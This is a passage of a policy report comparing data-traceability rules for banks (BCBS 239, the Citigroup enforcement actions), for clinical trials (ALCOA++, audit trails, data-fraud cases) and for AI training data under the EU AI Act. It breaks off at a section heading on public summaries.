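At Citigroup, an American G-SIB, data problems lasted for years despite enforcement action by regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises the group's main bank, Citibank, while the Federal Reserve supervises the group as a whole. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. It ordered the bank to correct them and to seek the OCC's clearance before any significant acquisition. If progress was too slow, the OCC could restrict the bank's business further or demand changes among its senior managers and directors. At the same time, the Federal Reserve ordered Citigroup, without fining it, to fix weaknesses that it had already raised with the group, including poor management of data quality.

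The OCC acted under its general power to stop unsafe or unsound banking practices, and did not need BCBS 239 to do so. The ECB also relies on broader banking law when it escalates a case.

Both agencies penalised the company again in July 2024, almost four years after the first order and a $400 million fine. The Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $60.6 million for making too little progress on data quality and lacking adequate controls to manage the risk in the meantime. The OCC fined Citibank $75 million for violating the 2020 order, and amended the order to require the bank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the repairs. The OCC acknowledged meaningful progress overall but singled out data as a persistent weakness.

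In December 2025 the OCC withdrew the 2024 amendment. This removed the extra requirement on resources but left the 2020 order in force, so the withdrawal was not a finding that Citibank had repaired its data.

The Citigroup case is good evidence of how slowly a very large bank can repair its data, even under orders and repeated fines. It is weak evidence about lineage in particular, because the agencies' announcements describe the data problems only in general terms. The case also doesn't show what Citigroup would have done without the penalties, and the bank might have moved even more slowly.

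### What the effort has bought

Nobody has published a reliable total for what banks have spent on BCBS 239, let alone on lineage. The ECB says that repairs are often costly, take time and carry significant risk, but it doesn't give a sum. The risk is that a bank can damage a working system while replacing it. A bank's own accountants might struggle to isolate the cost of lineage, because many banks have merged their BCBS 239 work with projects on financial reporting and on plans for winding the bank up in a crisis. A new database may serve all of these.

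The evidence of benefits is mostly examples from supervisors. According to the ECB, banks with strong risk data could respond to the pandemic by refining warning indicators and adjusting lending limits for the hardest-hit industries. Some built new reports to track what happened as borrowers' payment holidays ended. After Russia invaded Ukraine, banks with business in the region suddenly had to work out their exposure under new sanctions and report it more often.

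Private credit, which means loans made by investment funds instead of banks, is a less dramatic example of the same weakness as Calder Freight. It is worth more than €1 trillion worldwide. One department of a bank may lend to such a fund, another to the fund's investors, and a third to the companies that the fund owns. If the fund gets into trouble, all three sets of loans may lose value together. To see how much it could lose, the bank has to connect the loans, and the links between them are harder to spot than a takeover. The ECB worries that some banks can't make these connections.

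These examples make it plausible that good risk data helps in a crisis, but they don't show how much it helps or how much of the benefit comes from lineage. Banks with good data probably also have better managers and bigger IT budgets, either of which would help in a crisis. The ECB also mentions a bank that closed a portfolio during market turmoil without substantial losses, which it attributes to the bank's cautious demands for collateral and its early stress tests. Data may have supported both, but the example is stronger evidence for prudence than for traceability. The ECB has also spent years pressing banks to do this work, so it has some interest in finding it worthwhile.

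Better evidence would be a comparison of a bank's losses from bad data before and after it improved its lineage. The ECB's examples include no such comparison. A bank could start by adding an estimated loss to each entry in its register of data faults. Some of the most important losses would still be missing, such as those from a loan the bank would have refused if it had known its true exposure.

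Banks argue that complete lineage is not worth the cost. The ECB has largely accepted this for minor fields, since it asks for full lineage only for key indicators and the critical data behind them.

The argument is weaker for the critical data itself. The Basel Committee's newsletter suggests that banks can secure funding for automated tools by showing that lineage cuts costs and improves efficiency. But if those savings were large and obvious, banks would hardly have needed a decade of pressure. Some of the benefit goes to people outside the bank. When a large bank fails because it misjudged its risks, depositors, borrowers and taxpayers may bear some of the loss, and the bank has little reason to consider that when it sets its data budget. Lineage for critical data could therefore be worthwhile for the public even if it is a poor investment for the bank's shareholders. Without loss figures,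 neither side can show whether the benefits exceed the costs.

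## How do clinical trial rules keep data traceable?

In a drug trial, the company testing the drug analyses the results, while the hospitals and clinics that see the patients keep the original records. An inspector can therefore compare the company's figures with records that the company doesn't control. A bank, by contrast, holds both its risk reports and most of the records behind them.

### Who holds what

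An investigator, usually a doctor, runs the trial at each hospital or clinic, known as a site. The investigator keeps the source records, such as charts and laboratory notes, where the data is first recorded. The sponsor receives the data from all the sites and analyses it. Contractors do much of the work in between, such as supplying data-entry software, testing blood samples or sending staff to check the sites' records. Regulators can inspect all of these organisations.

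The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes the current text of the main international standard for running clinical trials as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under E6(R3), trial sites, such as hospitals, report each patient's data under a code that the investigator can match to a name. An inspector therefore has to go through the site to trace a row in the sponsor's database to a patient's chart.

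A sponsor can hand any of its tasks to a contractor but remains responsible for the result, and it must also oversee any important work the contractor subcontracts. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* covers what the contracts should include, such as the sponsor's right to audit the contractor and the contractor's duty to show its documents to inspectors.

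The sponsor must never have sole control of the data. Under EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), it should be possible to check all trial data the sponsor holds against a copy the sponsor does not hold. A central server that only the sponsor runs does not meet this requirement. Neither does having an independent contractor store the data but send each site its copy through the sponsor, who could alter it on the way. The bank rules have no close equivalent, because a bank mostly reconciles its own systems with each other.

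### The ALCOA qualities

ALCOA began as five qualities that a trial record should have. A later version, ALCOA+, added four more. EMA's 2023 guideline uses ALCOA++, which adds traceability, as PQE Group's *EMA publishes guideline on computerized systems and electronic data in clinical trials* explains. EMA defines the ten roughly as follows:

| Quality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows which person or system produced the data. |
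| Legible | People can read the data in its original context, and can fully reverse any compression, encryption or coding. |
| Contemporaneous | A person or device captures the data at the time of the observation, and the system takes the time from an external standard. |
| Original | The record is the first capture of the observation, or a certified copy of it. |
| Accurate | The data correctly represents the observation. |
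| Complete | The record contains enough to reconstruct the event, including the audit trail. |
| Consistent | Definitions and methods stay the same throughout, and checks catch contradictions. |
| Enduring | The data stays intact for as long as the law requires. |
| Available when needed | Reviewers can readily get at the data. |
| Traceable | Every change is visible, has an explanation if it needs one, and leaves the original information readable. |

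"Accurate" here means faithful to the observation, so a correctly copied reading from a faulty blood pressure cuff still meets the standard. For devices that send readings straight into the trial's systems, EMA also wants a record of the device's identity and last calibration. That record could help someone notice the fault and find every other reading from the same device.

Trial regulators use "data integrity" to mean the whole set of qualities, not only completeness and freedom from unauthorised change. *Data governance* (Bregnhoj, 2025) lists it among the terms that E6(R3) defines for the first time.

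EMA applies the ALCOA++ qualities to all data in a trial and wants an audit trail for every electronic entry, whereas the ECB expects full lineage only for a bank's most important data. In a trial, the importance of the data mainly affects how closely people check it. Tracing all data is easier for a trial than for a bank, because the sponsor decides in advance what data to collect and can buy software that logs every change from the first day.

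### The US rule on electronic records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, in 1997. The rule requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that record each action to create, change or delete a record (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). A change must not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record, and the FDA can inspect the computer systems and copy the trail.

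Part 11 does not explicitly require the audit trail to include a reason for each change. E6(R3) and EMA's guideline add this requirement "where applicable". Without a reason, an inspector who sees that 140 became 130 can't tell a corrected typing error from an attempt to improve the results.

Part 11 covers the form of electronic records, and other FDA rules determine which records a company must keep. The FDA has chosen not to enforce some of Part 11's provisions on audit trails, system validation, retention and copying. The record-keeping duties in other FDA rules still apply, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025). In October 2024, the FDA issued further guidance on using Part 11 in clinical research. Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems, Records* (2024) describes this guidance as an aid to sponsors, investigators and contractors.

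The US rule is looser where the data originates. The DiMe Society, a digital medicine organisation, notes that the FDA does not intend to assess hospitals' electronic health record systems against Part 11, although the sponsor remains responsible for the quality of the data it submits. Under E6(R3), the sponsor should assess these systems, including their security and audit trails where appropriate, when it chooses trial sites. The sponsor should therefore find out before the first patient joins whether a hospital's software overwrites old values without logging the change.

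### The international guideline and its legal force

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together drug regulators and industry associations to agree on common standards. In January 2025 it adopted E6(R3), which has a new section on data governance that covers data from capture to destruction. Under E6(R3), nobody should switch off an audit trail. Staff may edit one only in rare cases, such as removing a patient's name included by mistake, and they have to log and justify the edit. Anyone who corrects data should give a reason and support it with source records from around the time of the original entry. When data moves between systems, staff should check that nothing was lost or changed.

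EMA's 2023 guideline is more specific about software. The system should log changes field by field, since an entry that records only that someone edited a page of 30 readings is of little use. Ordinary users should not be able to turn off the audit trail, and if an administrator does, the system should log it. Reviewers should also be able to export the whole trail as a data file, so that they can search for patterns across patients and sites.

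The EU gives these standards more legal weight than the United States does. EU law requires sponsors and investigators to follow the principles of good clinical practice, and EMA's guideline is meant to help them comply. The main part of E6(R3) took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. The FDA published it as final guidance in September 2025, but that guidance binds neither the FDA nor the public, and a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law (Federal Register, 2025). Part 11, by contrast, is a binding US regulation and was still in force in August 2026.

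ICH changed the rules again in June 2026 by adopting a second annex to E6(R3), which will take effect in the EU on 15 January 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The annex covers trials that take place partly in patients' homes and trials that reuse data from other sources, such as health records and insurance claims. It was still a draft in the United States when the FDA finalised the main guideline. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the FDA also plans to propose simpler applications for Phase 1 trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in people. This proposal may have little effect on how sites keep their data, because it concerns applications to start a trial.

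E6(R3) leaves the retention period for trial records to each country's law. PQE Group, a consultancy, gives the EU period as 25 years. EMA treats data that loses its integrity within the period as equivalent to lost data, so a sponsor that replaces its database after ten years has to transfer the audit trail along with the readings.

### One blood pressure reading

Suppose a sponsor is testing a drug for high blood pressure. At 9:12 on 4 March, a nurse measures a patient's systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, as 130. Her entry in the hospital's electronic chart, which logs her name and the time, is the source record.

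At 11:40 a hospital coordinator copies the reading into the case report form, which the sponsor uses to collect trial data, but types 140 by mistake. The system logs the patient's code, the field, the value, the coordinator's username and the time. The software's automatic check would have flagged 1,400, but it accepts 140 because that is a plausible blood pressure.

Two weeks later a monitor, who checks the site's data for the sponsor, compares the form with the chart and notices the difference. The monitor opens a query, a written question attached to that field, and the system logs who asked it and when. Under E6(R3), the sponsor's staff can't change data that a site has entered without the investigator's agreement. The coordinator checks the chart, changes 140 to 130 and gives "copying error" as the reason. The audit trail now shows both values, who made the change, when and why. The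 investigator then reviews the visit and signs for it electronically, and the signature records a name, a time and what the signature means, such as approval.

When the site has answered all its queries, the sponsor locks the database by removing permission to edit it, and the system records that change. In a blinded trial, where the people involved don't know who received the drug and who a placebo, the lock should come before anyone reveals the groups. Otherwise someone could see which corrections would favour the drug and make only those. Changes after the lock should be exceptional, and they need the investigator's authorisation and an entry in the audit trail. The sponsor also has to include them in the final trial report.

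A programmer then extracts the data, which creates another log entry, and converts it into the formats of the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC). These formats give every sponsor's data the same structure, so reviewers don't have to learn a new layout for each trial. In SDTM, CDISC's format for collected data, the reading has its own row, with the patient's code, the visit, the test, the value 130 and the unit. A second format, ADaM, holds the data for analysis. If the patient's pressure was 152 at the start, the ADaM row shows a change of −22. That row can also name the SDTM dataset, column and record number that the 130 came from. A separate file, define.xml, describes each column and how the programmer calculated it.

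Neither dataset contains the 140. The EMA does not require data extracted for analysis to include the audit trail, so anyone who wants to see the original mistake must check the data-entry system or an archived copy of its log.

Finally, a statistical program averages the changes for the results table. Under E6(R3), the sponsor has to keep the programming records, and each output should be traceable to the program that produced it. An inspector who doubts the average can follow it back through the program and the two datasets to the database, and then to the nurse's entry in the chart.

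If the group had 100 patients, the uncorrected error would have shifted the average by only 0.1, which hardly matters. But if a site made the same mistake with every patient, or only with patients on the placebo, the errors could change the trial's conclusion.

### Checking the data against the chart

The monitor's comparison of the form with the chart is called source data verification. It catches copying errors, but comparing every value at every hospital is slow. E6(R3) allows monitors to check a sample, and to change its size if earlier checks find problems. The checks should cover the data that the monitoring plan marks as most important, such as the blood pressures in this trial, while a patient's height might get less attention.

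In risk-based monitoring, the sponsor works out beforehand which errors could harm patients or distort the results, and concentrates on those. Analysts can also compare all the sites from a central office, looking for missing data, extreme values and readings that vary less than they should. If one clinic reports almost the same blood pressure for everyone, the sponsor can send a monitor there first.

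Central analysis can catch problems that source data verification misses. If someone invented a reading and wrote it in both the chart and the form, the two would match. Central analysis might still expose the invention by finding unnaturally uniform numbers, or an audit trail showing that someone entered a month of visits in one evening.

Monitors work for the sponsor or its contractor, but they must not take part in the trial's clinical work at the site they monitor. The sponsor can also order a separate audit of how it runs the trial. Regulators can ask for an audit report if they suspect serious violations, but they don't do so routinely because auditors might then be less candid.

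The regulator's inspectors can visit the sites, the sponsor and the contractors, and do some of the work remotely. EMA expects them to get full, read-only access to the relevant computer systems on request, so they can check the live records rather than a selection prepared by the sponsor. The sponsor must make sure that patients have consented to this access. An inspector can choose a patient from the sponsor's results and ask the hospital for the chart.

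### Why sponsors have to take the rules seriously

A company can't normally sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and the trial data is the main evidence that the drug works. Regulators can therefore penalise bad records by refusing to rely on them. EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (April 2026) applies this penalty to software. Sponsors have to validate their systems, which means showing with documented tests that they work as intended. If a sponsor can't produce this evidence, inspectors may recommend that EMA's medicines committee disregard the affected data, depending on how critical it is.

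The sponsor could then have to repeat a trial, and would earn nothing from the drug in the meantime. Bank supervisors rarely have such direct power, and Citigroup kept operating while it repaired its data. But the threat matters little for a university trial whose results nobody will submit for approval, although other legal duties still apply. It also puts less pressure on a company once the drug is on the market.

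Sponsors usually buy their software, and a vendor may refuse to show how it tested the product. Under EMA's 2026 notice, sponsors must not use such a system in a trial, even if it is widely used and has been on the market for a long time. A comparable rule for AI would be a problem for developers who train on text written by closed models.

The rules also make individuals answerable for the data. By signing, the investigator confirms that the site's data is complete and meets the original ALCOA standard. EMA says one signature just before the database lock is rarely enough, because by then it is hard to review months of data properly or fix problems at the site. Under Part 11, each electronic signature belongs to one person and is treated as equivalent to a handwritten one. Companies must have written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign. An investigator who approves false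 data therefore can't easily blame the software or a colleague.

Inspectors can check these signatures against the independent source record. The sponsor has the most to gain from a good result, but it would need the hospital's help to make the charts match falsified data. The hospital has its own reason to keep the charts accurate, because it needs them to treat patients. This check protects less well against a dishonest investigator, who may be able to falsify both the chart and the form.

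Some trial data has no paper or hospital original. If a patient records her pain each evening in a phone app, the first permanent electronic entry is the source record, and it may be stored on a contractor's server. The ban on sole control by the sponsor matters most here, because nobody can check the entry against a chart. AI developers have a similar problem with web text, since a page may change or disappear after they copy it.

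## How often do clinical data rules fail, and what catches the failures?

FDA inspectors find some fault at roughly a quarter of the trial sites, laboratories and companies they inspect, and serious faults at about 2%. Fabricated data seldom shows up in those figures, but it has done a lot of damage. Since 2015 European regulators have moved to suspend hundreds of generic medicines because they could no longer trust the laboratories that tested them. In the cases with the most public detail, the fraud came to light when someone noticed that results from different people were too alike, or asked for the original data and couldn't get it. None of these frauds was discovered through an audit trail.

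### What inspectors find

The FDA's bioresearch monitoring programme inspects investigators, sponsors, laboratories and ethics boards, and gives each inspection one of three grades. "No action" means that nothing needs to follow. "Voluntary action" means that inspectors found objectionable practices, which the FDA expects the site to fix without being forced. "Official action" means that the site's condition is unacceptable and that the FDA's staff recommend regulatory action. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* covers 1,076 inspections that received a final grade in the year to September 2024:

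| Who the FDA inspected | Inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |
| Bioequivalence laboratories and clinics | 137 | 73 | 63 | 1 |
| Sponsors and their contractors | 99 | 83 | 15 | 1 |
| All others | 231 | 176 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1,076 | 816 (76%) | 238 (22%) | 22 (2%) |

That year was typical. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites* gives almost the same shares for about 5,600 inspections since fiscal year 2019. Formal warning letters are even rarer. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* counts ten in 2025, all to investigators.

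The FDA lists the most common faults but doesn't say how often each occurs. At trial sites, they include departures from the trial's written plan, inadequate or inaccurate patient records, and poor records of what happened to the trial drug. Bioequivalence studies test whether a generic medicine releases the same amount of active substance in the body as the original. Inspectors found something to correct in nearly half of their inspections of these studies, compared with about a fifth of their inspections of investigators. The laboratories' common faults include poor record-keeping and discarding results without a good reason.

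European inspectors grade individual findings rather than whole sites. EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025) covers 67 sites. Inspectors visited 52 of them routinely and 15 because of a specific concern. They recorded 324 major findings and 11 critical ones, the most serious grade. Together, these average five per site. The report doesn't include the number of sites with a critical finding, but it can be at most 11 of the 67, or 16%.

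Problems with records accounted for much of the total. The largest groups were essential documents, with 41 findings, and source documentation, with 38. Inspectors found source records that were incomplete, inaccurate, written late or inconsistent with the case report form. These records lacked basic ALCOA qualities that regulators had been requesting for decades. EMA held the sponsoring company solely responsible for nine of the 11 critical findings and no investigator solely responsible for any.

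None of these percentages applies to clinical trials in general, because inspected sites are not a random sample. EMA's medicines committee requests inspections to support decisions on particular drugs, and regulators often pick sites that enrolled many patients or whose data looks odd, which probably raises the rates. But a site working on a drug that is up for approval knows that inspectors may come, so it may keep better records than a university clinic that doesn't expect an inspection. A clean grade is also weak evidence of honest data, since it means only that a few inspectors found nothing in a few days.

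### Laboratories that copied their data

Generic drug makers often hire one contractor to run an entire bioequivalence study. The contractor recruits healthy volunteers, gives them the drug, takes their blood, measures the drug in it and writes the report. There may be no separate hospital records to check the results against, so a dishonest contractor can falsify everything from the first entry onwards.

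French inspectors visited one such contractor, GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, in May 2014 and examined electrocardiograms (ECGs), the heart tracings used to check study volunteers' health. According to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*, GVK had submitted one person's results as those of several people. The trade article *Data Integrity* reports that at least ten employees took part between 2008 and 2013. Each tracing was presumably real, so a reviewer looking at them one at a time would have found little to object to.

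The ECGs were not used to show whether a generic matched the original, but EMA's committee still concluded that it could not rely on the site, because the manipulation was systematic, lasted at least five years and involved many staff. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* says that the agency recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines, while around 300 could stay on the market because other data supported them. The European Commission made the decision binding in July 2015. There was no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

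Mezher (2015), in *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues*, reports that an FDA inspection of GVK did not corroborate the French findings for products sold in the United States. The two agencies may have looked at different studies, but the disagreement shows how much an inspection's findings depend on which records the inspectors examine.

Spanish inspectors visited Synapse Labs, in Pune, in November 2020 and November 2022. EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2023) says that their critical findings cast serious doubt on the laboratory's data. The trade article *GCP Inspection Reveals Deficiencies at CRO in India* describes unclear source documents, deficient computer systems, and drug profiles that looked duplicated. A profile is the curve of how much drug is in one volunteer's blood over time. People absorb and break down drugs at different speeds, so two volunteers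 should hardly ever produce the same curve.

EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports that EMA reviewed over 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for EU companies. The agency found enough other evidence to support only a small number and recommended suspending the rest, although there was no evidence of harm. The same document dates the Commission's binding decision to May 2024, three and a half years after the first of two inspections. National authorities could postpone a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

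The FDA's 2025 case against Raptim Research, a laboratory in Navi Mumbai, is the most instructive of these because the agency published its reasoning. Raptim ran tests that measure how a drug passes through donated human skin. It divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces, ten for the generic drug and ten for the original, and plotted a curve for each piece. FDA inspectors spent five days there in April 2023, but the strongest evidence came later, when the agency's analysts compared data from different studies.

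In one pair of studies, done about a month apart, the curves from eight donors in one study nearly matched curves from supposedly different donors in the other. A second pair had the same problem. With few exceptions, matching points differed by less than 20%, the margin Raptim used to decide whether a second measurement of the same sample had reproduced the first. Yet pieces of skin from a single donor varied widely, as expected biologically. In its letter to the laboratory, the FDA (2025) says that Raptim appeared to have reused or remeasured one donor's samples and recorded them as another's, and concludes that Raptim created falsified data.

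Raptim replied that well-controlled tests can produce nearly identical curves. It also hired an outside auditor, who found no evidence in its records that anyone had reused samples. The FDA was not persuaded. It said it would not expect study records to document the steps someone took to falsify data.

The drug companies could not easily have noticed the matching curves, because the studies belonged to different sponsors and each sponsor would normally have seen only its own data. Raptim and the FDA had both sets, but the problem still took a while to catch. The FDA (2025) says it had carried out several inspections connected with Raptim's data between 2019 and 2023. In 2025 it wanted companies to repeat the skin studies elsewhere or withdraw their products, though it had no sign that the drugs were unsafe or ineffective.

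The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* list five contract laboratories whose studies the agency has rejected since 2016, including Synapse, Raptim and Panexcell. At Panexcell, in Mumbai, inspectors found samples from different patients that were "exceptionally similar", according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*. Inspectors are still finding new cases. RAPS reports that in March 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Vedic Lifesciences, also in Mumbai, over falsified and inaccurate reports of nonclinical studies.

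Many of these cases involve copying, partly because it is an easy way to fake data and partly because it is easy to spot. A forger who starts from a real curve and changes every point by a random 30% would be much harder to catch, and nobody knows how many have done this.

### The Surgisphere papers

In May 2020 two leading medical journals published studies of Covid-19 patients based on a database owned by Surgisphere, a small American company. The paper in *The Lancet* reported on about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents and linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial. The other paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, dealt with heart disease and blood pressure drugs. Both papers claimed to analyse existing hospital records and neither was a clinical trial,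 so the rules for trial sponsors and sites did not apply.

Outside scientists began to object almost at once. In an open letter, more than a hundred of them pointed out that patients on different continents were improbably similar and that the paper did not name the hospitals. Journalists at *The Guardian* noticed that the paper counted 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the official national figure was 67. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly filed an Asian hospital under Australia. The journalists then rang seven large hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney whose patients would almost certainly have had to be in the database, and all seven denied being involved with it.

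Surgisphere's founder was an author of both papers. His co-authors on the *Lancet* paper had not seen the raw data and now commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, citing confidentiality and its agreements with hospitals, and the auditors withdrew. The journals retracted both papers on 4 June, less than two weeks after the hydroxychloroquine study appeared.

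The papers were retracted because nobody could check the data, which doesn't establish that Surgisphere invented it. The case is still a good argument for a duty to keep and produce source records. Both papers had passed peer review. If the journals had also required a list of hospitals and a way to confirm it, a few phone calls before publication could have shown whether the data was real.

### How much each kind of check catches

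John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screens papers for the journal *Anaesthesia*, has measured how much difference it makes to see the underlying data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021) covers 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of them, and only the manuscript's summary figures, such as averages, for the other 373.

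He judged that 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) contained false data, compared with six (2%) of the trials without them. He called trials "zombies" if they were so badly flawed that nobody should trust them, and put 26% of the first group and 1% of the second in that category. The signs he looked for included runs of values that repeated further down a column. Averaging removes such patterns, so a reader who sees only the average has almost no chance of finding them.

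The gap overstates the effect of having the spreadsheets, because Carlisle didn't receive them at random. The journal tended to ask for them when something already looked wrong, and later requested them routinely for trials from certain countries. Carlisle also judged the trials alone, and nobody checked his verdicts by visiting the hospitals, so the 44% doesn't estimate how many trials contain false data. But selection is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, and the 2% is almost certainly too low.

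Unlike Carlisle, the monitors who carry out source data verification have access to charts. TransCelerate, a consortium of large drug companies, has examined how much of the data their checks change. In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014), Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,168 trials and found that, on average, sites corrected 3.7% of the data after first entering it. Source data verification led to corrections to 1.1% of the data. The other corrections came from automatic checks, data managers' questions and staff who noticed their own mistakes.

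In a trial with 10,000 recorded values, monitors would compare thousands of entries with the charts to correct about 110. Most of those errors, like the single misread blood pressure in a group of 100 patients, would make no difference to the result. The finding is plausible, although TransCelerate's members pay for this monitoring and would like to do less of it. The study counts corrections, so it can't show how many mistakes people avoid because they know a monitor is coming. It also provides little evidence about fraud.

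Central statistical monitoring, in which analysts compare data across all the sites, is better suited to finding invented data. Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring*, used data from a heart trial in which investigators had already established that 9 of 109 centres fabricated data. They built five risk scores from features such as how much the readings varied. The scores ranked a fabricating centre above an honest one 90% to 95% of the time. These figures overstate the scores' accuracy because the researchers tested the scores on the same centres they had used to build them. The scores raised few false alarms in a second trial, but that trial had no known fabrication, so it could not show whether they would catch a new case.

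Even a good statistical test produces mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites fabricate data, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest sites. It will flag 9 fabricating sites and about 50 honest ones. That greatly shortens the list of sites to visit, but someone still has to check the charts, appointment books and laboratory records at about 59 sites to find out which ones fabricated data.

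Some evidence suggests that investigating sites flagged by statistical tests improves ordinary data quality. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,111 sites, across 159 trials, that were flagged in this way and then investigated by trial staff. The data became less unusual at 83% of them. Some of that would have happened anyway, because a site that stands out by chance usually looks more normal later. In two older trials that had not used the method, the data became less unusual at 56% of comparable sites. The benefit is probably closer to the difference of 27 percentage points, but that estimate is uncertain because the older trials supplied few sites. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sells the monitoring software.

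### When the first entry is false

An audit trail starts with the first entry. It would show if the nurse in the blood pressure trial later changed a reading to make the drug look better. But if she invents a reading of 130 without measuring anyone, the log shows a prompt, signed and unaltered entry that accurately records what she typed. Similarly, a log can accurately record the download of a poisoned web page without showing that the page was poisoned.

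Catching a false first entry requires evidence from outside the log. At Surgisphere it came from hospitals and official death counts, and at Raptim from the other studies in the FDA's files. Sometimes it comes from an employee, who may know that nobody took a measurement, which is very hard to prove from documents. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA in 2005 that the company had invented much of the data in its drug applications. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to related charges in 2013, and the settlement came to $500 million.

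Detailed logs have uses beyond catching outright fabrication, such as making some other kinds of cheating visible. The FDA's second complaint about Raptim was that, in studies of drug levels in blood, the laboratory rejected valid results after the fact and measured the samples again. The agency feared this would let Raptim repeat tests until it got the answer it wanted. Inspectors could see the repeat testing because the rejected runs were still in the records. If Raptim had been free to delete them, only the final results would have remained.

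Logs probably deter some fraud too. A clinic that wants to fake a month of visits convincingly has to make the entries on the right days, from the right accounts and at believable hours, and anyone who helps could report it. Statisticians can also test each time stamp for signs of fabrication. Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud logs prevent, and staff at GVK continued their fraud for at least five years in an industry that expects inspections. Logs may be less of a deterrent to a laboratory where ten people cooperate than to one person tempted to adjust a few numbers.

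Lineage records help most after someone discovers a fraud. Regulators knew which medicines depended on GVK's studies and which had other supporting evidence, so they could leave about 300 on the market. Without that link between each approval and the laboratory that tested the drug, they would have had to investigate every generic or trust them all. The records are much less useful for telling good data from bad within a dishonest laboratory. The FDA told companies that it had no reason to believe any of Raptim's laboratory-based studies and rejected them all, including those in which it had found nothing wrong.

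## What must AI developers already record or disclose about training data?

Some jurisdictions already require developers to record or disclose information about their training data, but most of the rules cover whole datasets or websites, not individual documents. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to keep records for regulators and publish a summary. California requires a shorter public summary. A Chinese national standard comes closest to the clinical trial rules because it covers the source of each sample of training data, but it is officially voluntary.

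### EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate data rules for "high-risk" systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores people for loans, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Some of the banks' credit models will therefore have to meet the high-risk rules too.

Article 10 covers both the history and the quality of a high-risk system's training data. The developer has to manage the data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes where the data came from and how the developer collected, labelled, cleaned or combined it. The developer also has to look for gaps and harmful biases. The data should be representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

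Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires only datasheets that give a general description of the training datasets, their provenance and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. National regulators and the outside assessors who certify some products can see these documents, but the public can't. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

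None of this applies yet. Most of it was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

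Annex XII of the EU AI Act requires a model's developer to tell companies that build on the model the type and provenance of its training data and how the data was curated. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model, for example, needs this information to describe the training data because it has never seen the data itself.

### EU records for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

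Annex XI sets the minimum contents. On data, the developer has to cover:

- the type and provenance of the data, and the number of data points;
- how it obtained and selected the data;
- how it filtered and cleaned the data;
- what it did to detect unsuitable sources.

The required detail depends on the size and risk of the model. Annex XI doesn't specify whether "provenance" means a sentence about web pages collected between two dates or a list of every page. It also doesn't require an automatic log, so a developer could write the description after training had finished. A trial sponsor that wrote its records afterwards would fail the "contemporaneous" part of ALCOA.

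Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the documentation in Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to every developer. A developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Developers that release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces), don't have to keep these records. The most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, are not exempt. The exemption spares small research groups some work, but it leaves a security gap, because other developers often build on open models and inherit the effects of whatever was in the training data.

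### The public summary

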